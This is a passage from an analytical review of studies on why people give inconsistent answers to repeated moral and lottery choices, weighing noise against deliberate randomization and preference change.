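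In Study Two, people gave their usual answer about 99% of the time on the uncontroversial comparisons and 86–88% of the time on the controversial ones. The contrast was weaker in Study One, where only one of the three supposedly controversial comparisons divided people much. They gave their usual answer 89.7% of the time on that one and 94–95% of the time on the other two.

A constant error rate cannot explain this difference, because the same people answered both kinds of question. If slips are equally likely on every question, the uncontroversial comparisons put their rate at about 1% at most. Instability on the controversial comparisons in Study Two was 12–14%, so at least 11 percentage points of it must have another cause.

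A confirmation step in Study Two supports the same conclusion. After each choice, a window named the patient who was about to receive the kidney, and the participant had to confirm or go back. Participants went back less than 2% of the time on every repeated comparison, including the controversial ones, so few of the inconsistent answers can have been misclicks that the person would have noticed. The window was less likely to catch other mistakes, because someone who had misread the number of dependents would have confirmed the choice, as would someone who confirmed everything out of habit.

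The results also suggest that most participants had an opinion. On the comparison where A won 52.9% of the time, the group split almost evenly, as it would have if everyone had tossed a coin. But average stability on that comparison was 86.4%, compared with the average of about 59% expected from tossing a coin on 20 showings. On each controversial comparison, three or four participants scored below 60%, while 15 to 23 never changed their answer. The even split therefore came mostly from participants disagreeing with one another. Still, only five of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time on all six comparisons.

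### Slow answers and close calls

Boerstler and colleagues first asked whether people were inconsistent because they rushed, in which case leaving out quick answers should raise stability. When they left out every answer in Study Two that took less than nine seconds, average stability went from 93.1% to 92.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence that haste doesn't matter, because slow answers come disproportionately from close comparisons. The remaining questions are therefore harder, which could hide any benefit of taking more care.

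For the three controversial comparisons in Study Two, they then separated the answers that matched a person's usual choice from those that did not. The unusual answers were slower on all three, averaging 11.4 seconds against 10.0, 13.7 against 9.1, and 12.4 against 9.1. This could mean that people started toward their usual answer, reconsidered, and changed it, but the times alone don't show this.

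However, the averages pool answers from different people, so unusual answers can be slower on average even if nobody takes longer over their own unusual answers. Suppose three quarters of participants have a strong preference and the rest are indifferent. In the drift-diffusion model with a threshold of 1 and a drift of 2, those with a strong preference give their usual answer 98% of the time and take 0.48 units of time on average. Indifferent participants choose each patient half the time and take 1.00 units on average. Overall, 86% of answers match the person's usual one, about the same as in Study Two. But 90% of the unusual answers come from indifferent participants, who are slow whichever patient they choose, so unusual answers take about 0.95 units on average and usual answers about 0.56. In a real survey, reading time would make the relative difference smaller but would not reverse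 it.

A fairer test would compare each person's unusual answers with that person's own usual answers to the same question. Even a difference between them would not show whether inconsistency reflects deliberation or noise, because some versions of the diffusion model also predict a difference, as the previous section explained. Across people, average response time correlated weakly with stability in Study Two (−0.16), and no correlation was detectable in Study One.

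Boerstler and colleagues found no clear sign of another possible cause, confusion when patients differ in many ways at once. In Study Two, the patients in all three controversial comparisons differed on five features, but so did those in the uncontroversial comparison described above, where four of the five differences favored the same patient and stability was 99.0%. In Study One, comparisons with three differences were less stable on average than those with four. With only six repeated comparisons per study, the researchers could not rule out a small effect of the number of differences, but stability seems to depend on whether the differences favor opposite patients.

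Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each participant's choices and used it to give each patient a priority score. On the controversial comparisons, people were more consistent when their scores for the two patients were further apart. This was the clearest association, with a correlation of 0.43, and it remained when the researchers allowed for differences between participants in average stability and in how strongly the score gap affected stability.

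Part of this association may come from how the researchers fitted the model, since inconsistent answers can help make two patients' scores similar. They fitted each person's weights to all of that person's answers, including the repeated comparisons, which made up a fifth of each session in Study Two. If someone chooses patient A half the time and patient B half the time, the model will fit those answers better by giving the two patients similar scores.

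### A larger study

Keswani and colleagues avoided this problem by estimating closeness only from comparisons they did not repeat. They also had far more participants. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 completed at least three sessions with valid answers, and 132 of those completed all five. Sessions were about 45 hours apart on average.

The researchers set the expected difficulty of the six repeated comparisons in advance by varying how many of the eight features favored each patient. In the two easiest comparisons, seven features favored one patient and one favored the other. In the next two, two features favored each patient and the rest were equal. In the two hardest, four features favored each patient. Average instability ranged from about 6% to 20% and was lowest on the two easiest comparisons.

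| | Boerstler and colleagues, Study One | Boerstler and colleagues, Study Two | Keswani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 19 | 52 | 404 |
| Sessions | Up to 10 | Up to 10 | 3–5 |
| Showings of each repeated comparison | Up to 10 | Up to 20 | 6–10 |
| Patient features | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Instability | About 1% on uncontroversial comparisons; 5–10% on those meant to be controversial | About 1% on uncontroversial comparisons; 12–14% on controversial ones | 6–20% |
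| Answers used to estimate closeness | All | All | Non-repeated only |
| Overall size of fitted weights | Normalized | Normalized | No normalization described |

This comparison between questions is strong evidence that difficulty matters, because the same people answered all six questions and the researchers did not need a fitted model to rank the questions. But the argument that instability reflects people's mental processes also relies on a regression that predicts stability from difficulty, model entropy and average response time.

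Difficulty, entropy and response time all have negative coefficients. Stability falls by 4.3 percentage points when difficulty rises by one unit, meaning that the fitted gap between the patients shrinks by one unit. It falls by 11.7 points when entropy rises by one unit. A rule that weighs two features equally has an entropy of 0.69 and one that weighs six equally has an entropy of 1.79, so stability is about 13 points lower for the more complex rule. Response time is scaled from 0 for a person's fastest answer to 1 for their slowest, and stability is 8.1 points lower at the slowest. The evidence is weakest for response time, whose coefficient is about two and a half times its standard error, compared with more than 20 times for difficulty.

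Rescaling response times within each person is a sensible way to keep slow readers from looking like careful thinkers, but it makes the measure depend on each person's fastest and slowest answers. A participant whose answers take between 4 and 12 seconds gets a score of 0.5 for an 8-second average, while one whose answers take between 4 and 20 seconds gets 0.25 for the same average. The researchers removed times more than two standard deviations from the mean, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

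The previous section showed that strength-dependent noise can also produce the associations with difficulty and response time, so the signs of those coefficients are not evidence for deliberation over noise.

The size of the effect could be more informative. In the Bradley-Terry model, a fitted gap of 1 implies a minority rate of 27%, a gap of 2 implies 12%, and a gap of 3 implies 5%. A researcher could estimate a participant's gap from the comparisons that appear once, use it to predict the minority rate on the repeated ones, and check whether the actual rate is higher. If so, something else may be contributing, such as a change of rule between sessions; otherwise, strength-dependent noise is a sufficient explanation. A regression that fits a straight line can't make this check, because the predicted rate falls steeply at first and then levels off as the gap grows.

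### What the difficulty and complexity scores measure

Another problem with the regression is that careless answering can raise both the difficulty score and the complexity score. Errors shrink the fitted weights, so a participant who chose at random throughout would seem to find all six repeated comparisons extremely difficult, even the two in which seven of the eight features favor the same patient.

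*Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* (2026) states formally that multiplying the weights and the noise by the same number leaves every choice probability unchanged. Researchers usually deal with this problem by fixing the size of the noise, so carelessness shows up as smaller weights.

Boerstler and colleagues avoided this problem by normalizing each person's weights so that their squares add up to 1. Two people with the same priorities then get the same gap on the same comparison, even if one makes more errors. Keswani and colleagues give a formula that uses the fitted weights directly, and they describe no such adjustment. Unless they made one without mentioning it, their measure mixes how evenly matched a person finds the patients with how carefully that person answers.

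Research on what people will pay for things offers another way to separate the two. *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space* (2026) describes fixing the weight on cost and estimating the size of the noise instead, which expresses every other weight in money. In a kidney study, researchers could fix the weight on life years, so that a gap of 3 would mean one patient's advantage was worth three extra years of life. The method would not work for a participant who ignored life years, because it would involve dividing by a weight close to zero.

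Boerstler and colleagues' finding that closer choices were less stable suggests that carelessness does not fully explain Keswani and colleagues' result. But neither study both normalizes the weights and estimates them from separate questions, so it is hard to say how much of the coefficient for difficulty would remain if a study did both.

Normalizing would not fix the entropy measure, which already ignores the overall size of the weights and can make random clicking look like a complex rule. If all eight fitted weights are due to chance and vary by similar amounts, the average entropy is about 1.8, compared with a maximum of 2.08 (the natural logarithm of 8) when all eight weights are exactly equal.

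Carelessness also raises the measured entropy of someone who follows a rule, because the features they ignore rarely get a fitted weight of exactly zero. Suppose a participant cares only about life years, so their true entropy is zero. If the fitted importance of life years is 4 and each of the seven irrelevant features gets 0.3 by chance, the measured entropy is 1.31. If the participant applies the same rule less carefully, so that the importance of life years drops to 1 while the chance values stay at 0.3, the measured entropy rises to 1.95. In the regression, a difference of that size is associated with stability more than seven percentage points lower, although the participant considers only one feature in both cases.

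Few people in the study can have been clicking entirely at random. Each session included two comparisons as attention checks, in which one patient would gain no life years and was certain to reject the kidney. A person who guessed would have a 1 in 64 chance of passing all six checks across three sessions. But the checks were very easy, and someone could pass them all while only glancing at the harder comparisons. This partial inattention would be enough to shrink the weights and raise the entropy.

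People's own accounts offer a rough check on whether entropy measures complexity. At the end of the fifth session, Keswani and colleagues asked participants how much each feature had influenced them. The answers differed most from the fitted models among participants whose choices were most stable. Their models relied on few features, but they said they had considered more. This suggests that the rules people thought they were following differed less in complexity than the entropy scores imply. People may also overstate how much they considered, particularly in a survey about life and death, so the comparison does not show which measure is right.

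### Whether people's rules changed between sessions

Repeated comparisons are only a small part of each survey. To use the remaining answers too, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and used it to predict the participant's choice between every possible pair of patients. If a participant's rule stays the same, models from different sessions should give similar predictions, but some disagreement is inevitable because 60 answers are not enough to identify a rule exactly.

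The researchers simulated people who never made errors to estimate how much models fitted to different sessions would still disagree. In Study Two, for example, the simulated person gave the kidney to whoever had waited longer or, if the patients had waited equally long, to the one with more elderly dependents, and so on down a fixed list. Models fitted to different sessions of this person's answers agreed about 89% of the time. For real participants, models fitted to different sessions agreed 80–83% of the time, depending on the type of model. Models of two different people agreed 73–78% of the time.

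Boerstler and colleagues took the shortfall from 89% as evidence that people changed their decision-making between sessions. But errors could also cause a shortfall, because the simulated people applied their fixed rules perfectly and real people may not. Suppose a participant has a fixed rule but errors reverse 10% of their answers. Each session's answers would then include about six reversed ones, a different six each time. Models fitted to these answers would disagree more often than models fitted to error-free answers, even though the rule stayed the same.

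The real participants should be compared with simulated people who have fixed weights and make errors equally often. If models of the simulated people's sessions agreed 81% of the time, there would be no gap left to attribute to changes of rule. If they agreed 87% of the time, the remaining gap would be better evidence of change. The simulated people should also weigh features as each participant seems to. Someone who weighs several features about equally has more close comparisons than someone who follows a strict order of priority, so small errors in the fitted weights will reverse more of the predicted choices.

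Keswani and colleagues also compared models of answers from different sessions, and their result is harder to explain as noise. Agreement between the models, corrected for chance, fell as the time between sessions grew (rank correlation −0.12). If people had fixed values and made independent errors, a model of Monday's answers would agree as well with Friday's as with Wednesday's. The decline suggests that something about how people chose lasted for at least a session and then changed over several days.

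The effect is small. With a correlation of −0.12, the interval accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the ranking. The effect might also partly reflect differences between people. Participants who waited longer between sessions may have been less committed to the survey and therefore more careless, which would lower agreement at long intervals. Comparing short and long intervals for the same person would control for these differences.

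If the decline is real, it is evidence that something about the participants changed between sessions, but it is little evidence about whether they deliberated. A participant might come to care less about drinking after a visit from a relative, get tired of reading eight features and start to read only three, or be in a more generous mood one week than the next. Any of these would make sessions further apart in time less alike. Someone who deliberated at length over every comparison could also arrive at the same rule each time, and their answers would then agree equally well at any interval.

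The repeated comparisons allow a similar test that does not depend on fitted models. Participants in the larger study saw each of these comparisons twice in every session, so the researchers could check whether answers conflicted more often between sessions than within them. The stability score cannot show this difference because it combines all showings of a comparison and ignores their order.

### Four groups of participants

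Keswani and colleagues doubt that everyone's answers changed for the same reason. They split participants at the median twice, once by how stable their answers to repeated comparisons were and once by how well the models of their consecutive sessions agreed.

| Repeated answers | Session models | Participants | Pattern over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Entropy starts low and falls |
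| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Entropy starts higher and falls |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Entropy stays high |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Entropy is highest and stays high; fitted weights keep changing |

Falling entropy means that people with stable answers increasingly relied on the features they cared about most. Keswani and colleagues offer two explanations, either of which would produce this fall. People may have worked out what they thought as they made more choices, in which case their later answers are a better guide to their values. Or they may have become tired and looked for a shortcut, in which case their earlier answers are a better guide.

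The researchers mention two explanations for the people whose repeated answers and session models were both unstable. These people may have treated each comparison as a new problem instead of trying to be consistent, or their answers may have been more random. Two findings fit the second explanation. This group had the highest entropy, which noisy answers tend to produce. Its members also answered faster than the people whose repeated answers were unstable but whose session models agreed, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that unstable answers come from longer deliberation. This was the largest group in the study, so its behavior matters for the overall interpretation.

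Keswani and colleagues argue that these participants significantly changed the importance they gave to different features, and report a strong correlation (0.74) between their measure of change and session number. But the measure is a running total of the squared changes in feature importance from each session to the next, so it can never go down. It would also rise with every session for a participant whose values were fixed but whose weights were estimated imprecisely. The correlation therefore can't show whether people were changing their priorities or the estimates were just fluctuating.

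The division into groups may have a similar weakness. A participant's overall model stability is the sum of the agreement between consecutive sessions, from the first to the fifth. Most of the 404 participants did not complete five sessions, so their sums had fewer terms. Unless the researchers corrected for this, people who dropped out early would tend to be classified as unstable.

### Predicting each group's choices

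The groups also differed in how well AI models could predict their choices. Keswani and colleagues trained two kinds of small neural network, one based on the Bradley-Terry model, on each participant's answers separately. They also trained GPT-2, an early language model, on all participants' answers together. The Bradley-Terry network's error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. The difference was five points for GPT-2, but it made more errors than the individual models in every group.

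Some of this difference is unavoidable. If a person chooses patient A 80% of the time and the exceptions are unpredictable, even the best model will be wrong 20% of the time. Unstable participants should therefore be harder to predict under any of the explanations. Still, the least stable group was not answering entirely at random. The Bradley-Terry networks were wrong roughly 25–30% of the time when predicting these people's later sessions, whereas any model would be wrong about 50% of the time on random answers.

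Changes in the error rate over time are more revealing. Keswani and colleagues trained a model on one session and tested it on later sessions. If participants' values and level of noise stayed constant, the model should predict the last session as accurately as the one right after training. For the group that was unstable on both measures, the Bradley-Terry network became less accurate over time in three of four cases. When the researchers trained it on the first session, its error rate rose by about four percentage points between the 10th and 200th later comparisons. Some other groups showed smaller increases.

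Preference change is a natural explanation for both these results and the decline in agreement between sessions, but the error rate would also rise if people became more careless as the survey went on. Training a model on the last session and testing it on the earlier ones could help distinguish the two. The model should do worst on the first session if people's values drifted, since that session is furthest from the last, and best on it if people became more careless, since they answered most carefully then.

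### How people explain their choices

Choices alone give little information about what participants were thinking. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the public. The interviewers asked which features should matter, then presented three pairs of patients and discussed the reasons for each decision. They based two of the pairs on comparisons that had produced unstable answers in Boerstler and colleagues' research. The interviewees disagreed on both pairs, with 14 of the 20 choosing patient A in one and 12 in the other.

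Four of the 20 changed their minds about whether a feature was relevant while explaining it. Two did so about dependents when asked for their reasons. Another had said that working hours were irrelevant, but began to use them as a sign of quality of life after the transplant, "even though I said that shouldn't matter." Changing one's mind while explaining a choice is much closer to what people usually mean by deliberation than responding slowly is. It also fits the idea that preferences are constructed, since the new consideration came up only when the person had a particular pair of patients to think about.

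Six of the interviewees expressed uncertainty or a lack of confidence, and some wanted more information about the patients. The interviewers point out that missing information can make people inconsistent. A participant who reads that a patient has two dependents might imagine young children one time and teenagers the next, and so answer the same question differently.

The interviews also raise doubts about the fitted models. Half of the interviewees used cut-offs or otherwise transformed a feature before weighing it. One cared whether a patient had any dependents but not whether there were one or two. Others ignored small differences in waiting time, or considered waiting time only when the patients were otherwise similar. When the choice was hard, some relied on a single important feature and others gave each patient points. A model that multiplies each difference by a fixed weight represents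 the points system fairly well, but not the cut-offs. For the interviewee who cared only whether a patient had dependents, it would still count the difference between one dependent and two.

Interviews are better at showing that people can change their minds for reasons than at showing how often they do so in surveys. Asking someone to justify a choice may prompt thoughts they would not have had while clicking through 60 comparisons in 22 minutes, the average session length in the larger survey. The interviewers also saw each person only once, so they could not check whether those who changed their minds were the ones who would later give inconsistent answers.

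### Other moral dilemmas

Boerstler and colleagues cite an earlier study that gives some idea of how often people change their answers to other moral dilemmas for reasons they can report. It used sacrificial dilemmas, in which one person must die for several others to live. Over about a week, an average of 14% of participants reversed their judgment about whether to sacrifice the one person, with a range of 8% to 20% across dilemmas.

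That figure is the chance that two answers conflict, so it is not directly comparable with the kidney studies' minority rates. On the evenly divided comparison in Study Two, the average minority rate was 13.6%, which means that about 20% of pairs of answers conflicted, after allowing for the spread between participants. The kidney answers were somewhat less stable, though the dilemma study also let people answer "neither," which gave those who were torn an alternative to reversing.

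The participants in the dilemma study answered a third time a week later. Those who had reversed a judgment between the first and second weeks had about five times the odds of reversing it between the second and third. A lasting change of mind should make a second reversal unlikely, so this suggests that many of the first reversals did not last. This pattern would be expected if some people were nearly undecided and kept switching, either because of noise or because different considerations came to mind.

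The researchers also asked participants whether they had changed their minds because of thinking about or discussing the dilemmas outside the study. About 16% said yes, and these people accounted for less than a fifth of the reversals. People who scored higher on tests of reflective or open-minded thinking were not consistently more likely to reverse their judgments. These results are evidence against reflection between sessions as the main cause of instability. They are weaker evidence against deliberation during a session, because someone who weighed the considerations afresh each time might not remember having answered differently.

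Order can also affect repeated moral judgments in ways that independent noise would not predict. In *Stability and Shift in Repeated Moral Judgments*, Faiciuc (2025) repeatedly gave 179 people a version of the bridge dilemma, which asks whether to push one person to their death to save others. The number of lives saved rose and then fell in steps. Most participants were consistent, but 24.6% either switched at a threshold or showed hysteresis, meaning that their switching point depended on whether the number was rising or falling. For example, someone might first agree to push when the number reaches 50, but still agree when it has fallen to 20.

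Someone whose answers follow a simple threshold can have an entirely stable preference, since the number of lives is a good reason to change one's answer. Hysteresis is more interesting because the person answers the same question differently depending on what came before. Independent errors would not consistently favor the previous answer. But Faiciuc's figure combines the two patterns, so it does not show how many people's answers depended on the order. Those people might have been reasoning from their earlier judgments, or they might have noticed the sequence and wanted to seem consistent.

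## Lottery choices repeated within one experiment

These surveys don't affect which real patients receive a kidney, so a careless answer has no consequences for the participant. To estimate how close a comparison is, researchers also have to rely on the same sort of answers whose instability they want to explain. Lottery experiments are better in both respects. Experimenters pay participants according to the lotteries they choose. They can use a separate set of questions to estimate how much risk each person will accept, and so how far apart in value any two lotteries are for that person. They can also repeat a question without saying so, as a survey does, or announce the repetition. A session usually lasts about an hour, which leaves little time for anyone's values to change.

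### Switching when people know a question will return

Agranov and Ortoleva gave 80 students in Los Angeles ten pairs of lotteries. Each lottery had four equally likely prizes in tokens worth five cents each. The pairs were of three types:

| Type of pair | Lottery 1 | Lottery 2 | Difference in average prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominated | 98 for certain | 103 for certain | 5 |
| Easy | 85 for certain | 12, 14, 16 or 96 | 50.5 |
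| Hard | 38, 38, 38 or 77 | 16, 16, 94 or 94 | 7.25 |

The experimenters paid for only one of these choices, drawn at random at the end. If they had paid for all of them, participants would have had an ordinary reason to vary their answers, because choosing the safe lottery once and the risky one once spreads the risk. When only one choice counts, varying the answers just lets chance decide which lottery the person gets.

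In one part of the experiment, each pair of lotteries came up four times, scattered among the others and without warning. One of those four times, participants could also pay one token to have the computer toss a coin between the lotteries. In a later part, seven of the pairs came up three times in a row, and participants knew this in advance.

When the repeats were hidden, 90% of participants gave different answers to at least one pair, compared with 71% when the repeats were announced. Nearly all of this variation was on the hard pairs. On each hard pair, 39–51% of participants varied their answers to hidden repeats and 33–48% varied their answers to announced ones. On each of the other pairs, at most 6% did.

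Agranov and Ortoleva conclude that most participants varied their answers on purpose. This conclusion depends on their assumption that people do not re-evaluate the lotteries on immediate repeats. Under that assumption, noise can explain the 23% of participants who varied their answers only on hidden repeats, but not the 61% who varied them on both hidden and immediate repeats.

The participants' own explanations support this conclusion. At the end, the experimenters asked people why they had chosen different options on the announced repeats. Two coders classified the explanations and agreed on those of 52 participants. Of these, 41 said they had varied their choices deliberately, six said they had changed their minds, one was indifferent, and nobody reported a mistake. About 70% of those who varied deliberately mentioned hedging, diversifying, or balancing risky options with safe ones.

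These explanations are good evidence that people meant to switch, but weaker evidence that they preferred a mixture. One participant hoped to increase the chance of winning more tokens by varying the options. But varying can't raise average winnings above those from always choosing the lottery with the higher average prize. Some participants may have been following the sensible habit of diversifying, even though only one of their choices counted.

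The behavior also appeared with larger stakes and in choices that did not involve lotteries. In a shorter experiment with prizes ten times as large, 13 of 26 students at the California Institute of Technology varied their answers to one hard pair. In another, 57 students chose between $13 for each of three people and an unequal split of $17 for themselves, $27 for a second person and $1 for a third. Although they knew that the question would come up three times in a row, 42% varied their answers. This question resembles the one the health district asked the doctor, because the unequal split has a higher total but leaves one person with almost nothing.

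### Hard pairs and close pairs

Agranov and Ortoleva also argued that how close two lotteries are in expected utility does not explain who switches. In their regressions, whether a pair was labeled hard or easy strongly predicted switching, while the difference in expected utility added little predictive power. This would be a problem for strength-dependent noise.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues reply that the labels already measure closeness. The average prizes differ by at most 7.25 tokens in every hard pair and by at least 15 in every easy pair. The experimenters chose the pairs with a pilot study, looking for easy pairs on which most people quickly chose the same lottery, and hard pairs that split people evenly and took them a long time. Because people also tend to agree and answer quickly when one option is much better, this method was likely to sort the pairs by closeness. Once a regression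 includes the label, the utility difference has little variation left to explain.

To separate the two, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues ran an experiment with 103 participants in Zurich. They used the seven pairs from the announced part of the earlier experiment and added 30 new ones to fill the gap between easy and hard choices. Each pair appeared four times, and participants were not told in advance about the repetition. The researchers estimated each participant's attitude to risk from 20 other pairs, so inconsistency on the repeated pairs could not affect the measure of closeness.

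Participants varied their answers 1.5% of the time on the easy pairs, 16% on the new pairs and 50% on the hard pairs. Across all 37 pairs, average consistency rose with the average utility difference (rank correlation 0.71). Strength-dependent noise predicts this pattern, which removes the main reason for thinking that hidden switching needs a different explanation.

However, closeness in value can't fully explain switching, because people hardly ever switch on dominated pairs. The certain prizes of 98 and 103 tokens are closer in value than the lotteries in most of the hard pairs, yet only four of the 103 participants varied their answers. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues acknowledge that this is a problem for models that add a separate random error to each lottery's utility, though not for models in which the person's taste for risk varies.

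So Agranov and Ortoleva were right that hard pairs, besides being close, involve a trade-off, usually between a safer lottery and one with larger prizes. But this doesn't show that people switch on purpose, because someone whose taste for risk fluctuates from moment to moment will also switch only when there is a trade-off.

### Comparing people's answers with the mixtures they choose

After the hidden repeats, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues offered participants the five urns described earlier, to see whether people who had varied their answers would choose a similar mixture directly. Participants chose an urn containing both lotteries in 945 cases, about a quarter of the total. The urn matched the proportions of their four earlier answers in only 15% of those cases.

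Even if participants had randomized each answer independently using their chosen mixture, their answers would have matched it exactly in only about 41% of cases. The actual match rate was far lower. Randomizing this way would also have produced four identical answers about 25% of the time, whereas participants who chose a mixed urn had given four identical answers 61% of the time.

Most people who wanted a mixture had not produced one by varying their answers. Varied answers also often came from people who did not want a mixture. In 49% of the 716 cases in which a participant had varied their answers to a pair, the same person later chose an urn with only one lottery in it, although a mixture was free.

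Participants still chose a mixed urn more often when they had varied their answers (51% of cases) than when they had not (19%). Alós-Ferrer and colleagues attribute this to the options' closeness in utility. Their data fit that explanation, since the utility difference predicted both varied answers and mixed-urn choices.

Agranov and Ortoleva's own data also suggest that switching on hidden repeats is only loosely related to switching on announced ones. Across all pairs, participants who varied their answers to a pair's announced repeats were 35 percentage points more likely to have varied their answers to its hidden repeats. Among the hard pairs alone, the difference was only 14 points. Most of the apparent link therefore arises because hardly anyone switches on easy pairs in either condition. When Adamo and Coricelli repeated the experiment with 49 students, the difference was 20 points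 across all pairs and five points among the hard pairs, and the five-point difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

The urn test covers only hidden repeats. Participants did not know that a pair would return, so anyone who wanted a mixture would have had to randomize on what seemed to be a single choice. The test therefore provides little evidence about why people switch when they know a question will return. Feldman and Rehbeck compared announced repeats with mixtures that people chose directly, and found correlations of 0.3 to 0.4. But Alós-Ferrer and colleagues point out that much of the correlation comes from people who chose a single lottery throughout both tasks, which is not evidence that anyone carried out a mixture.

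### Offering a coin flip

In Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment, 29% of participants paid a token for a coin flip at least once. This is hard to explain if people have a definite preference whenever they choose, even one that changes from moment to moment, because they would do better to take the lottery they prefer and keep the token.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues examined coin flips in two further experiments. (They describe all three of their experiments as preregistered, but give registration numbers only for these two.) In one, 225 people recruited online saw the same 37 pairs twice, once with normal prizes and once with every prize halved. For each pair, they could choose either lottery or a free coin flip. Halving the prizes halves the difference between the average prizes and, under most reasonable assumptions, shrinks the difference in utility. Participants chose the coin 4.7% of the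 time with normal prizes and 5.5% with halved ones, a small but statistically significant increase.

The researchers take this as causal evidence that people randomize more when they are closer to indifference. But halving the prizes also gives people less reason to care about the choice, and the results for the easy pairs suggest that this mattered. Even after halving, the lotteries in the easy pairs were further apart than those in any hard pair with normal prizes. If closeness were the only cause, participants should have chosen the coin less often for the halved easy pairs than for the hard pairs with normal prizes. Instead, they chose it more often, 8.7% of the time compared with 4.7%. Some people may have used the coin because the choice was no longer worth the effort.

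The other experiment varied the price of the coin flip. Its 221 online participants saw seven pairs eight times each, four times with a coin flip available and four times without. They chose the flip 11.9% of the time when it was free and 4.5% of the time when it cost 10, 30 or 50 pence. Most participants (165 of 221) never paid for it.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues conclude that costly randomization is infrequent, which seems to conflict with the earlier result. But if 165 people never paid for a coin flip, then 56 (25%) paid at least once. That is close to the 29% in Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment, although participants in the later experiment had more opportunities to pay. The two teams mostly describe the same behavior in different ways. A sizable minority of people will pay for a coin flip, but they rarely do so.

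The more important result for hidden repeats is that people who often chose the coin were no more inconsistent than others when there was no coin (rank correlation 0.07, not statistically significant). The utility difference did not clearly predict coin flips here either, so this experiment gives no direct support to the idea that closeness in utility causes both coin flips and inconsistent choices. The experiment was not well suited to testing that idea because it used only seven pairs, nearly all of them very close or very far apart.

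At the end of the experiment, the researchers asked participants about the repeats. About 90% had noticed that some pairs came back, and 84% of those participants said they had tried to be consistent. Only 31 people said they had not tried. Ten of them mentioned hedging or something like it, and twelve said they had changed their minds. In Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment, by contrast, 41 of 52 people had switched on purpose when they knew about the repeats in advance.

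Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept that some people randomize deliberately, even when it costs them something, and that a few seem to have done so on the hidden repeats. But they think deliberate randomization accounts for only a small part of the decisions in their experiments.

### Looking for signs of a plan

If people switch on purpose when repeats are announced, they may plan their answers when they first see a pair. Response times offer some evidence of this. On Agranov and Ortoleva's hard pairs, the median participant took seven seconds on the first announced showing and two seconds on each of the next two. When the repeats of the same pairs were hidden, the medians were longer, at ten, seven and six seconds. People also took about two seconds to choose 103 tokens over 98 when they had just made the same choice, and two seconds is barely enough time to move the mouse and click.

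This makes it less likely that people evaluated the lotteries afresh each time. Familiarity alone is also a poor explanation, since someone who knew the prizes but was still weighing them should take longer over a hard pair than a dominated one. The average times did differ slightly, however. On the second and third showings, people took about 2.5 seconds on the hard pairs and 1.7 on the dominated ones, so they may have briefly reconsidered the hard ones.

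Even if people decided all their answers at the first showing, they did not necessarily plan to vary them. Someone who decides to take the safe lottery all three times will also answer slowly at first and quickly afterwards. Agranov and Ortoleva found no clear difference in speed on the announced repeats between participants who varied their answers and those who did not, though the first group should have been slower if planning to vary answers took extra thought.

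Adamo and Coricelli looked for better evidence in people's mouse movements. Participants clicked a button at the bottom of the screen, which made the two lotteries appear in the top corners, and had to start moving the mouse within half a second. The researchers measured the area between the path of the mouse and a straight line to the chosen lottery. The area is near zero for someone who moves straight to the chosen lottery, and large for someone who feels torn and drifts toward the other one first.

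In this experiment, 84% of participants varied their answers when repeats were hidden, and 65% did when repeats were announced. The average area stayed about the same across hidden repeats. Across announced repeats, it was largest at the first showing and then fell sharply. Adamo and Coricelli conclude that people planned their answers to announced repeats at the first showing and balanced their answers to hidden repeats against one another over the experiment.

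The drop in area after the first announced showing is open to the same objection as the drop in response time. Participants had just read both lotteries and knew where they were going, so their movements would be straighter whether they planned to switch, planned to repeat their answer, or had no plan.

On the announced repeats, participants' movements were more curved when they switched than when they repeated their first answer, which also counts against planning. Someone who is only carrying out a plan has already decided, so their movements should be equally straight in both cases. The extra curve suggests that people who switched were still weighing the lotteries, which is closer to what a noise model would predict. The curve could also come from habit, if the hand began to move toward the corner it had gone to a few seconds earlier.

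The evidence for balancing on the hidden repeats is weaker still. Independent noise would produce a stable average, because it follows the same distribution at each showing. The researchers also found that, for most participants, hidden switches were no more curved than other answers. But the simplest diffusion model treats the two options symmetrically, so it gives no reason to expect a difference. A direct test would check whether people's later answers offset their earlier ones. Three comparable showings per pair are too few for this, and Adamo and Coricelli mention the small number of repetitions as a limitation.

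Their most useful finding may be that participants differed. Twelve of the 49 varied their answers to hidden repeats of pairs in which one lottery dominated the other, where there is no reason to want a mixture. These participants moved more erratically when they switched, and they switched far less when the repeats were announced. Their switching on hidden repeats therefore looks like error. The other participants switched about equally often in both conditions, but switching on a given hard pair in one condition did not reliably predict switching on it in the other.

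### Whether people prefer the mixtures they choose

People choose mixtures at very different rates depending on how researchers offer them. This makes a direct choice of a mixture, the standard used so far for what people want, less reliable than it seems.

In *Ranges of Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2023) gave participants a list of choices between an even chance of $20 or nothing and a sure amount that increased from row to row. In each row, participants chose a number from 0 to 10 that set their chance of receiving the sure amount rather than the lottery. On average, they randomized between the two options for sure amounts from $5.30 to $11.90. About three quarters of participants randomized over a range of amounts on at least two of the three main questions, and only 21% never did.

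| How researchers offered a mixture | How often people chose one |
|---|---|
| Coin flip costing 10–50 pence (Alós-Ferrer and colleagues) | 4.5% of choices |
| Free coin flip, normal prizes (Alós-Ferrer and colleagues) | 4.7% and 11.9% of choices in two experiments |
| Choice of five urns (Alós-Ferrer and colleagues) | 25% of choices |
| Slider with 11 positions (Adeney) | About half of the answers people gave |
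| Number from 0 to 10 in each row of a list (Agranov and Ortoleva) | About half of the rows, among people who mixed |

The experiments used different lotteries, so the rates are not strictly comparable. But Alós-Ferrer and colleagues used the same hard pairs in two experiments, and participants chose a mixed urn 49% of the time in one and a coin flip 7% of the time in the other. The participants came from different populations, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. People may choose intermediate positions because the scale offers many of them, and some may use the scale to show how strongly they lean toward one option.

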